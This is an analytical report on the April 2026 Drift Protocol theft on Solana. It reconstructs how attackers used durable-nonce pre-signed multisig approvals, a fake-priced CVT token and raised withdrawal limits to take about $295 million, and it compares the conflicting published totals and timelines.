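# The Drift Protocol Hack of April 2026 and the Failure of the Exchange

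## What Drift was and what happened to it

On 1 April 2026 attackers took administrative control of Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, and withdrew about $295 million of its users' money. Drift stopped all trading that day. Its developers rebuilt the exchange, announced its new name, Velocity, on 1 July, and reopened it to everyone on 21 September, according to Blockworks, a crypto media and research company.

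Drift was a set of programs that ran on Solana, one of the larger blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, and Solana can run programs as well as record payments. Drift was part of decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain, rather than a bank or broker, provide trading, lending and similar services.

### Two thefts in one month

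The Drift hack was the first of two very large DeFi thefts that April. The second came 17 days later, on 18 April, when attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO by getting a forged message past the only verifier on its bridge between blockchains.

Three different totals circulate for these events, and it is easy to quote one in place of another. The smallest, roughly $577 million, covers Drift and Kelp DAO and nothing else. It comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), the work of a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, and it uses an early estimate of $285 million for Drift. (With Drift's own later figure the pair comes to about $587 million.)

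DefiLlama, a site that tracks DeFi platforms, counted $635.2 million in losses across 28 incidents in April 2026. *DeFi Sets New Hack Record as April Logs 28 Exploits* (yyctrader, 2026) reports that Drift and Kelp DAO made up 91% of that total. The record in that title is for the number of incidents; April ranked sixth in dollar losses. Halborn's *Top DeFi Hacks of April 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of over $630 million, with fourteen thefts above $1 million each.

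The largest total, about $650 million, comes from the security company CertiK, which counts scams as well as hacks. That probably explains some of the gap. Coinpedia's *Crypto Hacks Hit $650M in April, Biggest Losses Since 2022* (2026) repeats the figure but attributes the month's biggest loss to a platform named KiloEx, evidently an error for Kelp DAO. Its headline is also wrong if the Bybit theft counts, since thieves took $1.46 billion from that exchange in February 2025. ForkLog (2026) puts CertiK's dollar total next to DefiLlama's number of incidents, so readers could mistake the two for a single count.

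Claims from the spring that either theft was the largest of 2026 are also out of date. In September, attackers took about $351.6 million from the exchange Bitget, according to the first estimate in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026).

### How the exchange worked

Cindy Leow, David Lu and Chris Heaney founded Drift in 2021. At launch it had fewer than 100 daily traders and $1 million in total value locked (TVL), the market value of assets deposited in a DeFi platform. By September 2024 it had more than 200,000 users, had handled over $50 billion in trades since launch and had raised $52.5 million from investors, according to Schwartz (2024), in *Female-led Drift raises $25 million to expand Solana exchange*. Estimates of its size just before the attack vary. The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026) gives its TVL as $550 million, while Garcia (2026),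 in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, cites a figure of over $400 million in deposits from Drift's website. In December 2025 Drift's token holders were voting on whether to pay the developers $1.5 million a month out of trading fees.

Drift's main product was the perpetual future, a leveraged bet on an asset's price that has no expiry date. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet on bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, the maximum Drift offered in 2024 according to CoinDesk's *Solana DEX Drift to Airdrop 100M Tokens in Weeks* (2024). She holds a $20,000 position, so a 5% rise in bitcoin doubles her money and a 5% fall wipes it out. In practice, the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes it, a little before that point so that she does not owe more than she put in.

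Her $1,000 is collateral: assets that a user deposits to secure what she borrows or trades. Drift's selling point was the range of collateral it accepted, which by September 2024 covered 25 assets, from dollar-pegged tokens to a form of bitcoin that works on Solana. Drift could accept them because it was also a lender. All its perpetual futures settled in USDC, a dollar-pegged token that the company Circle issues. Drift's *Introduction to borrow lend* explains that when a user backed a trade with another asset, the program borrowed USDC on her behalf until she closed the trade.

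The money for those loans came from other users. Every deposit automatically joined the lending pools and earned interest. Borrowers had to put up collateral worth more than their loans, and the program discounted each asset's value according to how stable it was. At a hypothetical weight of 80%, $100 of a token would support $80 of borrowing.

Drift pooled its users' deposits. An early design document, Drift's *v0 Devnet Feature Paper*, describes one "Global Collateral Vault" for all users' collateral. After the attack, Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) cited a similar arrangement to explain why Drift could not simply return the remaining funds. All the lending markets shared a single pool, and paying some lenders before the borrowers had repaid would take money that other accounts depended on. Pooling allowed idle deposits to earn interest, but one sufficiently bad loan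 could empty the pool for everyone. The attackers took nineteen different kinds of token, according to Drift's *Incident Recovery Update*.

All of this depends on prices, which a blockchain program cannot look up itself, so it relies on a data feed called an oracle. Drift's early design took its prices from two outside providers, Pyth and Switchboard. The exchange uses the oracle's price to determine how much a user may borrow and when to liquidate their position. If the feed reports a price of one dollar for a token that nobody wants, the program will lend against it as if it were worth a dollar. The attackers exploited this with CarbonVote Token (CVT), a worthless token they had created.

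Drift kept a reserve against bad debts, called the Insurance Fund, and paid interest to users who contributed to it. The fund coped well with a sharp fall in the market in April 2024, when Drift liquidated about a tenth of $200 million in open positions and contributors lost a total of $11,600. But it held only about $20 million before the attack, and Drift had designed it to cover trades that went wrong, not theft.

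### Who controlled it

Schwartz's 2024 profile described Drift as a platform where only users control the funds, which was a fair description of everyday use. But someone had to be able to update the programs, add assets and adjust limits, and whoever could do those things could also reach the money indirectly.

Until 2024 that was Drift Labs, the company that developed the software. Drift then issued a voting token, DRIFT, and set up a DAO, an organisation whose members vote with tokens. Its plan for the one billion tokens gave 10% to existing users at launch and 22% to investors, and reserved the rest for development and for later rewards and grants. The Drift Foundation, under an independent director, coordinated decisions and appointed the first members of the Security Council, the group of signers who held Drift's administrative powers. Token holders were to elect their replacements.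 (Another branch of the DAO handed out grants and plays no part in the theft.)

According to Drift's announcement of the new arrangement, the Council's job was to introduce new markets, set risk limits and handle program upgrades. CoinDesk described this as day-to-day control and reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the first members would come from inside Drift. The Council had at least five members and could take emergency action without a vote. Drift did not publish the members' names in its constitution or on its governance forum.

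Token holders were much slower. According to Blockworks, their decisions took eight days, made up of four days of voting, a two-day cooldown and another two-day wait. Few of them voted. The constitution required yes votes from 2% of the tokens in circulation, but the quorum on the voting platform was 0.3% of the total supply until a proposal, *DIP 7*, sought to double it. The same proposal let the Council and the Foundation remove, at any time, any of the delegates who would vote on other holders' behalf. Token holders may have been at the top of the organisation chart, but the Council held the power that mattered on 1 April. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* records that some users said so afterwards and objected to the label "decentralised".

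### Keys, signatures and delays

The Council acted through a multisig, an account that can be used only when a set number of its key holders approve. At the time of the attack, Drift's multisig was "2-of-5", so it required approval from any two of its five key holders.

Those signatures governed the admin key, which could list assets, set oracles and change withdrawal limits on Drift. It worked like a building manager's master key, which opens every flat however good the tenants' own locks are. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, the attackers used these powers to list their worthless token and switch off the safeguards on withdrawals.

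On 1 April, Drift's multisig had no timelock, which is a mandatory delay between approving an administrative action and executing it. Some bank safes have a similar delay and stay shut for 15 minutes after someone enters the right combination, which gives staff time to call the police.

A durable nonce lets a signed Solana transaction stay valid for days or weeks, like a signed cheque that nobody has cashed yet. Normally, every transaction includes a reference to a recent state of the network, and the network rejects the transaction once that reference is more than about 150 blocks old, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. Solana's *Deferred Execution* gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo who has to sign and a controller in New York who has to approve, which is awkward to do within that limit. A durable nonce replaces the reference with a stored value that changes only when someone uses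 or cancels it.

This is risky because anyone with a copy of the signed transaction can submit it, and only the holder of authority over the nonce can cancel it. A signer who changes their mind may therefore be unable to withdraw their signature. Solana's *Durable nonces* now warns that a future release may drop the feature.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Drift first explained that the attackers had used durable nonces to prepare signed transactions in advance, and had then rapidly taken over the Council's powers. The company said that they had not exploited any flaw in its programs, and that it had no evidence of compromised seed phrases (the lists of words from which an owner can restore a wallet's keys).

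### In what sense Drift collapsed

Drift shut down and planned to relaunch, as The Next Web reported. It suspended deposits and withdrawals during the attack, and trading and borrowing also stopped, so users could no longer close their positions or take out their money. They eventually received a token representing a claim on a recovery fund. At the start of October, the fund paid about one cent for each dollar lost, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026). Open access returned nearly six months after the attack.

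For a customer, that is a collapse in the ordinary sense, but the business did not close for good. Drift Labs, the Foundation and the DAO all kept going under their old names, while Carrot, a smaller project that had routed its users' money through Drift, announced on 30 April that it was closing altogether. Coin Insider's *Velocity Restores Solana Derivatives Trading After Fixing Insurance Fund Bug* reported that the rebuilt exchange, Velocity, suspended trading on 25 November over a fault in its insurance fund and restored it the next day, but that deposits and new accounts, which it had suspended in October for a separate reason, remained closed.

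### Where the evidence comes from

- The blockchain record. Transactions on Solana and Ethereum are public, and BlockSec (2026), Four Pillars and TRM Labs each published an account of the attack that draws on them.
- Drift's disclosures. The company posted on X from the first day and later published a series of recovery updates. It is the main source on what happened among its own staff, and it also has its reputation to protect.
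- Forensic and intelligence attribution. Drift hired the security firm Mandiant, and in June Drift (2026) announced Mandiant's conclusion that a North Korean group was responsible. TRM Labs and another tracing firm, Elliptic, had already pointed to North Korea in their own analyses.
- Comparisons with other platforms. DefiLlama, CertiK, Halborn and TRM Labs keep tallies of thefts across the industry, each with its own rules about what to include.
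- The financial record. Drift published tables of the tokens that the attackers took and those that remained, and Velocity runs a public dashboard of what it has repaid.

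## The blockchain record of how the attackers gained control

At 16:05:19 UTC on 1 April, administrative control of Drift passed to an address that had made its first transaction the day before. The transfer took two Solana transactions, about a second apart. The attackers had been preparing them for at least nine days, and part of that preparation is also visible on the blockchain.

Two days after the theft, the security company BlockSec published *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an early reconstruction that combines public transactions with a timeline from Drift. It uses both because anyone can look up which addresses belonged to the Security Council's multisig, but only Drift could say who held them.

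### How a durable nonce works

Solana transactions expire as part of the network's protection against duplicates. Without that protection, the recipient of a signed $100 payment could submit it again and again. The network is too fast to keep its whole history in memory, according to *Drift Protocol Hack using Solana Durable Nonces* by Eiderman, a co-founder of the wallet software company Utila. It therefore checks for duplicates only among recent transactions and rejects any transaction that refers to an older block.

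Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*, a design document for the feature, mentions custodians, who hold assets for clients and may need more than a minute or two to produce a signature. Their way around the limit has four steps:

1. Someone creates a nonce account. This is a small record on the blockchain that holds a one-off value and the address of an "authority", the only party who can use or change the value.
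2. Whoever builds the transaction puts that value where the reference to a recent block would normally go. The first instruction in the transaction must be to advance the nonce, meaning to replace the value with a new one.
3. The signers sign, including the nonce account's authority. They can do this offline.
4. Someone submits it. The network does not find the value among its recent blocks, so it checks the nonce account instead. If the two values match, it advances the nonce and carries out the remaining instructions.

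Each nonce value works for only one transaction. According to Solana, if a transaction passes the nonce check but a later instruction fails, the network still uses up the value.

Suppose an attacker needs approvals from two people and has just tricked the first. With an ordinary transaction, the attacker has about 90 seconds to trick the second. The attacker could instead submit the first approval alone, but that would put the malicious proposal on the public record, where, as Eiderman points out, the other four signers and any security software could inspect it. With a durable nonce, the attacker can keep the first approval off the blockchain for as long as it takes to get the second, then submit both together, so nobody else sees the proposal until it is too late to stop it.

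Some made-up numbers give an idea of the difference. If two signers each make one mistake at a random moment in the same week, the chance that the two mistakes fall within 90 seconds of each other is about 1 in 3,400. With durable nonces the timing doesn't matter, and the attacker can use the pair whenever it suits. (A real attacker could improve the first figure a lot by sending both requests at the same time.)

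Security researchers knew about this danger. OtterSec (2025), a firm that audits Solana programs, published a warning by Chen in February 2025, after the Bybit theft. *Solana multisig security* asked whether a team could sign safely if its members could not see what they were signing, and concluded that durable nonces made this very hard because an attacker could collect signatures and use them at an indefinite later time.

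Chen's corrected check requires that no signer has a nonce account and that the signer's own address pays the transaction fee. If both conditions hold, the signature will expire in the normal way. Chen had first suggested only the nonce account condition, but a reader pointed out that a transaction can have several signers, so an attacker can supply their own nonce account and get the victim to add a signature.

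By 18 March, two weeks before the theft, Solana's documentation already included a warning that Solana might drop durable nonces, so the warning was not a reaction to the Drift hack. As of November, Solana planned to retire them but had set no date, and they still worked, according to Chainstack's *Solana durable nonces*.

### From 23 March to the eve of the attack

On 23 March, according to Drift's timeline, four durable nonce accounts appeared on Solana. Two were linked to members of the Security Council, and the attackers controlled the other two. BlockSec does not explain what the attackers' pair was for. The attackers may have used them as Chen's reader described, to carry a victim's signature on somebody else's nonce.

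These accounts are good evidence that by 23 March the attackers wanted signatures from two particular Council members. BlockSec infers that at least two of the five members had already signed something, but the accounts don't establish this, because anyone can create a nonce account and make another person its authority. Eiderman links to a transaction in which he says the attackers did this. The attackers may already have had the signatures, but nobody submitted those first approvals, so the blockchain has no record of them.

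The next day, the wallet that would later receive the stolen money made its first transactions. PIF Research Labs' *The Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) counted 61 of them in 29 minutes, costing less than a dollar in total, and describes them as a rehearsal. A Solana wallet needs a separate sub-account for each kind of token it receives, and PIF says that the attackers were opening these in advance for seven tokens in Drift's vaults. But PIF's list leaves out JLP, which made up more than half of the theft by value, and includes JPYC, which is missing from the breakdown of stolen tokens in QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026). The transactions were probably some sort of test, but they were not the complete preparation that PIF describes.

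Drift then moved its administrative powers to a new multisig on 26 or 27 March, as a member of the Council was being replaced. Blockworks gives the earlier date, while BlockSec and QuillAudits give the later one; the difference may only be due to time zones. According to QuillAudits, only one of the new multisig's five signers came from the old set.

According to BlockSec, this invalidated any approvals the attackers had collected, presumably because those approvals were for a multisig that no longer controlled anything. The attackers had to collect approvals again.

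It is less clear whether the change also made Drift easier to attack. One claim is that the old multisig required three signatures out of five. OneKey's *Drift Exploit Raises Red Flags* relayed a report that the threshold changed to 2-of-5, which suggests it was different before. But BlockSec treats two approvals as enough on 23 March, before the move. Neither BlockSec nor QuillAudits cites a transaction that establishes the old threshold, although anyone who has the old multisig's address should still be able to find its settings on the public record. The two nonce accounts linked to members fit a threshold of two, but attackers who needed three signatures might also have started with two. The 2-of-5 figure is certain only for the multisig in force on 1 April.

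Choudhury (2026), writing for the security company Range in *Inside the Drift Exploit*, says that the move also removed an earlier timelock, which delayed administrative actions by "typically 24 to 72 hours". The word "typically" suggests that this describes common practice rather than a setting someone looked up, and Choudhury doesn't give a transaction for it either. No one disputes that the new multisig had no delay.

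By 30 March, three or four days after the multisig changed, the attackers had a new durable nonce account for a member of the new multisig. That date comes from Drift, and BlockSec follows it. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026), the analysis by the research firm Four Pillars, puts the account's appearance "one day before the attack", which would be 31 March. Eiderman gives the same timing for the accounts for both victims.

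The attackers needed two approvals, but only one new nonce account appeared after the move to the new multisig. This may be because one member had stayed on. A nonce account belongs to an address regardless of which multisig the address is in, so the one the attackers had created for this member on 23 March would still have worked. The attackers would still have needed a new signature from the member, because the old one referred to the old multisig.

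A signature carries no date, but the nonce limits how old it can be. The network derives each new nonce value from a recent block, and Chen notes that nobody can predict it. So nobody could have signed a transaction using the new account's value before that account existed. If the account created on 30 March supplied the value for one of the two approvals, that approval was at most about two days old when the attackers used it. The other was probably no older than the new multisig.

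The preparation took weeks, but the approvals that mattered came in its last few days. This timing rules out the account in Garcia's Fortune article, in which the Council approved transactions that would take place weeks later. It also rules out the one in PIF, which suggests that the attackers had everything signed during the rehearsal of 24 March or shortly after it.

According to c4lvin, another address, which would later become Drift's administrator, made its first transaction at 15:05 UTC on 31 March, the day before the attack. It made 29 transactions in all, the last 27 hours after the first.

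### Two transactions, about a second apart

Drift's Council used Squads, a common multisig program on Solana. Neodyme's *Squads Multisig v4* describes how members vote on proposals and Squads carries out the approved ones through a vault, which can sign transactions much as an ordinary key would. On the morning of 1 April, the Council's vault was Drift's administrator.

The attackers needed to replace it with their own address. The table combines BlockSec's sequence with the exact times from QuillAudits, and its last entry comes from Blockaid's *$285M Gone*. A slot is the period in which Solana can produce one block, normally about 0.4 seconds.

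| Time (UTC) | Slot | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 16:04 | | Drift makes a test withdrawal from its Insurance Fund |
| 16:05:18 | 410344005 | The first transaction creates a proposal to change Drift's administrator and records one approval |
| 16:05:19 | 410344009 | The second transaction records another approval and executes the proposal |
| 16:05:39 | | The attackers first use their new powers |

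The four-slot gap is consistent with the timestamps. Four slots at 0.4 seconds each take 1.6 seconds. Because the timestamps record only whole seconds, two transactions 1.6 seconds apart can have timestamps of 18 and 19 seconds past the minute. BlockSec and Blockaid also put the two transactions four slots apart.

The second transaction began by advancing the nonce, which made the old signature usable. It then recorded the second member's approval, bringing the total to two. Squads required two approvals and no waiting period, so the next instruction in the same transaction could execute the proposal. This sent an UpdateAdmin instruction from the vault to Drift's program. Because the vault was still Drift's legitimate administrator, the program accepted the instruction as it would have accepted a genuine change of administrator.

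This transaction is also the best evidence for the multisig's settings, and anyone can check it without relying on Drift or a security firm. The proposal executed with two approvals, so the threshold could not have been three. The last approval and the execution happened in the same transaction, so there was no delay between them.

Even a one-hour timelock would have made this transaction fail. On Solana, either all of a transaction's instructions take effect or none do, so if the execution had failed because it came too early, the approval would have failed too. And since a failed transaction still uses up its nonce, the attackers would have needed a new signature. To get past a timelock, they would have had to submit the approval separately and then wait out the delay while the fully approved proposal to seize control of Drift was publicly visible.

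The order of the two transactions mattered for a similar reason. If the second had arrived first, it would have tried to approve a proposal that didn't yet exist, and the attackers would have wasted the signature. They may have left a few slots between the transactions to prevent this, although ordinary network delays could produce the same gap.

BlockSec argues from the timing of Drift's test withdrawal that the attackers were watching the blockchain and waited for a legitimate operation to succeed, to be sure the system was working normally. This is plausible, since they had already adapted to the change of multisig. But reading a public blockchain leaves no trace, and the one-minute gap could be a coincidence.

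### The claim that the takeover came five hours earlier

PIF Research Labs gives a different time for the transfer. It says that the one signer carried over from the old multisig proposed the change of administrator five hours before the theft, and that a new signer approved it within a second. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Drain $285 Million From Drift in 10 Seconds* repeated this account, which implies that the attackers had held the admin key since late morning.

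If that were true, Drift would have had five hours to notice that it had lost control, and would have made its test withdrawal while someone else was the administrator.

It is almost certainly wrong. PIF does not identify the transactions it describes, whereas BlockSec gives shortened identifiers for both of its transactions and QuillAudits gives their slots and times to the second. PIF's other details also match the later pair, at 16:05, which had two approvals one second apart and a transfer that took effect at once. It would be odd for the attackers to have done the same thing twice in one day, since the first time would have given them everything they needed.

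A time-zone error is one possible explanation. In April, 16:05 UTC is 11:05 in Chicago, so reading the Chicago time as UTC would place the transfer exactly five hours too early. PIF doesn't say how it arrived at its figure, so this is a guess.

PIF published its account about a day and a half after the theft, while the attackers were still moving the stolen money, and some of its other numbers don't fit either. For instance, it reports that the attackers sent $463 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum, far more than they stole. Its times for the steps after the takeover are more reliable, and Blockaid gives the same time for the first step, 16:05:39. PIF's claim about who signed is also plausible, because a proposal from the carried-over member and an approval from a new one would fit the single nonce account that appeared on 30 March.

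### What the signatures cannot settle

Investigators at first disagreed about how to interpret these transactions. Coinspeaker's *Drift Protocol Vault Loses $270 Million in Potential Exploit* quotes Jiang Xuxian, founder of the security firm PeckShield, as saying that the admin keys "were definitely leaked or compromised". SolanaFloor's *Drift Protocol Exploited for $285M via Malicious "CVT" Token Manipulation* cites another security firm, OShield, which reported that the attackers had compromised two multisig keys. BlockSec wrote that the signers' keys were not compromised and that the attackers had misled two people into signing. Drift gave a similar account. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* (2026) reports Drift's view that the attackers had obtained the approvals in advance, probably through social engineering, which means manipulating people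 rather than breaking software.

The blockchain record can't show how the attackers obtained the signatures. When Solana checks a signature, it confirms only that a particular private key signed a particular transaction. The result is the same whether the key's owner understood and agreed to the transaction, the owner's screen displayed something harmless, malicious software on the owner's computer swapped one transaction for another, or a thief had copied the key.

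The use of durable nonces counts against the simplest version of the stolen-key theory. Attackers who had copies of two Council members' keys could have signed whatever they liked on 1 April, without collecting signatures beforehand. The nonces make more sense if the attackers had only occasional chances to get a signature, whether by deceiving the members or by interfering with their computers. This isn't proof, because someone with a few minutes' access to a member's device would also want to save a signature for later.

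Eiderman thinks that the members signed blind, as Bybit's staff had done in 2025 when they approved what looked like a routine transfer. He adds that most wallets give no warning when a transaction uses a durable nonce, so the two members probably did not know that what they signed would not expire. This is a reasonable guess about wallets in general, but nobody can confirm it from the blockchain, which records the final transaction and not what the signers saw on screen.

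The speed of the second attempt is harder to explain from public information alone. Four of the five signers were new, and within about four days the attackers had an approval from at least one of them. The new multisig's membership was public, but only as a list of addresses. The attackers had to know who held an address before they could send that person a request or get into their computer, so they must have learned that somewhere else.

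## How a worthless token was exchanged for $295 million

Once the attackers controlled Drift's settings, they made the exchange accept their own CarbonVote Token (CVT) as collateral at a price they chose. They then borrowed real assets against it and never repaid the loans.

### Making the token

On 11 March the attackers withdrew 10 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from Tornado Cash. This was worth about $21,000 at the 1 April price. Tornado Cash is a mixer. Many people pay into it and later withdraw to new addresses, which makes it hard to match withdrawals to deposits.

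Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, reports in *Drift Protocol* that the attackers moved the funds to Solana and created about 750 million CVT on 12 March, at a cost of $1.19. They kept roughly 600 million, by Blockaid's count.

The attackers then had to give CVT a price. They put about $500 into a pool on Raydium, a Solana exchange where people trade against a shared pot of two tokens instead of with each other. For the next three weeks they bought and sold CVT between their own wallets, a practice called wash trading. Each purchase pushed the price up and the matching sale pushed it back down, so the price stayed near $1 while CVT built up a history of trades. This is cheap because the main cost is the pool's trading fees, most of which normally go to whoever funded the pool.

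TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) puts the pool at "a few thousand dollars" instead of $500. Either way, the pool was so small that its price was very weak evidence of what a large holding was worth.

To see why, suppose the pool held $500 and 500 CVT. In the standard design, ignoring fees, the number of dollars times the number of tokens must stay the same after each trade, in this case 250,000. Someone who sells 500 CVT leaves the pool with 1,000 CVT and $250, so they receive $250, or 50 cents per token. Someone who sells 500 million CVT receives just under $500, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent per token, because they can't take out more dollars than the pool holds.

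Accounts differ on how the $1 price reached Drift. TRM Labs writes that Drift's oracles picked up the artificial price, which suggests that the wash trading distorted the exchange's usual data feeds. But c4lvin and Blockaid report that the attackers ran the feed themselves. They had set it up on Switchboard, where custom feeds are fairly easy to create. This version is better supported, because PIF Research Labs also found the Switchboard setting in the CVT market's configuration.

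If the attackers controlled the feed, they could presumably have made it report $1 without any trading. They may have traded CVT to make it look respectable to anyone who searched for it, or because they had built a feed that read its price from the trades, as Blockaid's account suggests.

### Three changes in one transaction

At 16:05:39 UTC on 1 April, 20 seconds after they took over as administrator, the attackers sent a single transaction that changed three things.

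The attackers listed CVT on Drift by creating a new lending market, number 63, and assigning their own Switchboard feed as its oracle. They did not name the market, so it went live as "Default Market Name".

It also set CVT's collateral weight to 100%, with no discount. PIF gives 80% to 90% as the usual range, and c4lvin notes that a new market starts at or near zero until an administrator raises it. The attackers also zeroed the penalty that lowers the weight of very large positions and the fee that rewards outsiders for liquidating a bad loan.

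Finally, the transaction raised the withdrawal limits in five markets, which guarded against sudden large outflows. According to The Defiant, a crypto news site, Drift's post-mortem on a 2022 incident had described how unchecked withdrawals and leverage could let an attacker empty the vault in one transaction.

PIF and Blockaid both give the old and new settings as very large numbers, such as 25 trillion for USDC, because the program counts in each token's smallest unit. The table converts these numbers to whole tokens and compares them with the amounts the attackers took.

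| Market | Old setting | New setting | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | 25 million | 500 million | 71.4 million |
| JLP | 5,000 | 500 million | 42.7 million |
| dSOL | 5,000 | 500,000 | 45,292 |
| WETH | 2,000 | 5 million | 2,201 |
| cbBTC | 100 | 5 million | 164 |

Choudhury writes that the attackers raised the limits 20-fold, but that is true only of USDC. For JLP the increase was 100,000-fold.

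The old JLP setting was worth less than $19,000, which would be a strange cap for a market holding over $150 million. The setting was probably the level below which the guard did not apply, so raising it above the market's total holdings switched the guard off.

In all five markets the attackers took more than the old setting, so they had probably worked out in advance which limits would get in their way. They also took 14 other kinds of token whose limits this transaction did not change. Those limits may already have been loose enough, or the attackers may have changed them later. Their administrator address was still sending transactions at 18:05 UTC, two hours after the takeover.

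### Borrowing against CVT

At 16:06:04 the attackers opened an ordinary user account on Drift, and three seconds later they deposited 500 million CVT. Leaving out the size penalty, which they had switched off, the amount they could then borrow was roughly:

borrowing power = quantity × oracle price × collateral weight

The table shows this calculation for different prices and weights. The honest price, a ten-thousandth of a cent per token, comes from the pool example, and 80% represents an ordinary weight.

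| Case | Quantity | Oracle price | Weight | Borrowing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest price, ordinary weight | 500 million | $0.000001 | 80% | $400 |
| Honest price, attackers' weight | 500 million | $0.000001 | 100% | $500 |
| Attackers' price, weight of a new market | 500 million | $1 | 0% | $0 |
| Attackers' price, ordinary weight | 500 million | $1 | 80% | $400 million |
| Attackers' price and weight | 500 million | $1 | 100% | $500 million |

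The false price mattered more than the weight the attackers set. With CVT at $1, even an ordinary 80% weight would have let them borrow more than they eventually took. They still had to raise the weight from its starting value of zero, because at zero they could not have borrowed against CVT at any price.

The exact price on the feed is a little uncertain. *The Drift Exploit* (2026), by Hypernative, which sells blockchain monitoring, values the deposit at roughly $500 million, or about $1 per token. PIF gives only a value of over $100 million. A value close to $100 million would not have been enough, because the attackers needed a price of at least 59 cents to borrow $295.7 million against 500 million tokens at full weight.

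The attackers could have used a lower token price if they had deposited more tokens, and c4lvin reports a larger deposit of 785 million CVT. But only 750 million CVT existed, and PIF, Blockaid, Hypernative and Rekt all report a deposit of 500 million.

This borrowing power let the attackers withdraw other users' deposits as loans. They had no reason to repay, because the collateral they would lose was worth a few hundred dollars at most. Drift was left holding 500 million CVT and could not pay back its depositors.

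### What they took

The table is based on the list of stolen assets from Drift Protocol.

| Asset | Amount | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLP, a share in the trading pool of Jupiter, another Solana exchange | 42.7 million | $159.3 million | 53.9% |
| USDC | 71.4 million | $71.4 million | 24.2% |
| cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin | 164 | $11.3 million | 3.8% |
| SOL, Solana's own currency | 125,000 | $10.4 million | 3.5% |
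| USDT | 5.6 million | $5.6 million | 1.9% |
| USDS, another dollar-pegged token | 5.3 million | $5.3 million | 1.8% |
| WETH, a form of ETH that works on Solana | 2,201 | $4.7 million | 1.6% |
| Twelve others | | $27.6 million | 9.3% |
| Total | | $295.7 million | 100% |

The other twelve were mostly further forms of SOL and bitcoin, along with $4.1 million of a joke currency called Fartcoin. BlockSec and Blockaid also list JTO, another Solana token, among the stolen assets. This is probably a mistake, since Drift lists about 160,000 JTO among the assets that were left.

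Several accounts say that the attackers took about half of Drift's assets, which is right if the exchange held DefiLlama's figure of $550 million. But the vault they were emptying held $309 million beforehand, according to The Defiant, and the stolen assets come to about 96% of that.

### Why the totals differ

BlockSec put the loss at $285,279,417.69, and Drift put it at $295,706,374.93. Almost all of the $10.4 million difference comes from one line item, the 125,000 SOL.

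BlockSec counted only what arrived at the attackers' main receiving account. The Defiant reported on the day of the theft that 125,000 SOL had gone to a different address, so BlockSec's method would have missed them. QuillAudits' itemised list, which totals $285.26 million, also omits them. Its only SOL entry is for 0.03 SOL, worth $2.74.

Subtracting $10,426,959.98 for the 125,000 SOL from Drift's total of $295,706,374.93 and adding back the $2.74 gives $285,279,417.69, which matches BlockSec's total exactly.

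This shows where the two totals differ, but it doesn't make either more reliable. Drift and BlockSec were probably working from the same data, since their counts could match this closely only if they used the same prices for every token. The match also doesn't establish who controlled the second address, which The Defiant described only as unlabelled. The main reason to count the SOL as stolen is that Drift does. On that basis, $295.7 million is the better total, and $285.3 million is the part that went to one account.

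Drift's recovery plan put total losses at $295,426,725.97, about $280,000 less than the total for Drift's list of stolen tokens (Drift Protocol, 2026). Drift doesn't explain the gap, but the recovery plan's figure measures losses in users' accounts rather than tokens stolen, based on users' positions when the exchange halted and on prices from 16:06:00, just before the first withdrawal. Both figures are close to the $295 million that Drift usually quotes.

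### Ten seconds or two and a half hours

Published figures for how long the theft took range from 10 seconds to two and a half hours, but most seem to be reasonable measurements of different things.

The 10-second figure comes from PIF and covers the time from 16:06:09, when the attackers withdrew 41.7 million JLP, to 16:06:19, when they withdrew about 2,200 WETH. They made four other large withdrawals in between. At Drift's prices, the six withdrawals were worth about $232 million, or 78% of everything stolen.

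PIF thought six transactions in 10 seconds was too fast for a person and concluded that the attackers had signed every withdrawal in advance, a claim that SecurityWeek repeated. But the attackers needed the Council members' signatures only for the takeover. After that they were using their own keys, and a simple script could have signed and sent the transactions that quickly.

Rekt reports that the whole $285.26 million was taken within 128 seconds. It places the first withdrawal 30 seconds in, so its count must start with the change of settings at 16:05:39, which puts the last withdrawal at 16:07:47. However, its amounts for each token match those in QuillAudits' list, which gives totals for the entire theft and no times. The 128 seconds may therefore cover only a first pass through the vaults.

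BlockSec and TRM Labs both report 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, while QuillAudits counts 33 transactions. A duration of 12 minutes would put the end of the main theft at about 16:18.

Hypernative's figure is about two and a half hours, and it says that the attackers took only $17.5 million in the first 12 minutes. The $17.5 million figure is almost certainly wrong, because the JLP withdrawal alone was worth $155 million, and Choudhury and PIF give the same time for it, to the second.

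Crypto News Australia's *$200M Hack Hits Drift Protocol as Solana DEX Freezes Activity* also appears to confirm that time, though it probably gives the wrong time zone. It says about 41 million JLP left the vault at 9:06 a.m. Eastern time, which would be three hours before the takeover. But 16:06 UTC was 9:06 a.m. on the US west coast.

The whole incident could still plausibly have lasted two and a half hours. Degen Decoded's *Drift Protocol Hack (2026)* (2026), a blog post that relays findings from the tracing firm Chainalysis, puts the last confirmed withdrawal at around 18:31. According to Drift's recovery plan, the exchange halted completely at 18:31:47, which was 2 hours, 25 minutes and 38 seconds after the first large withdrawal. If both times are right, withdrawals continued until Drift halted the exchange.

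The amount that left in those later hours is less clear. Rekt reports that when Drift confirmed the attack, soon after 18:00, the data company Arkham had tracked just over $268 million out of the vault, about $27 million less than the final total. Some of the difference may have left in the last half hour, or Arkham may not yet have identified every transfer. Drift's recovery plan also mentions addresses unconnected to the attackers that withdrew money by borrowing before the halt.

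### Who raised the alarm

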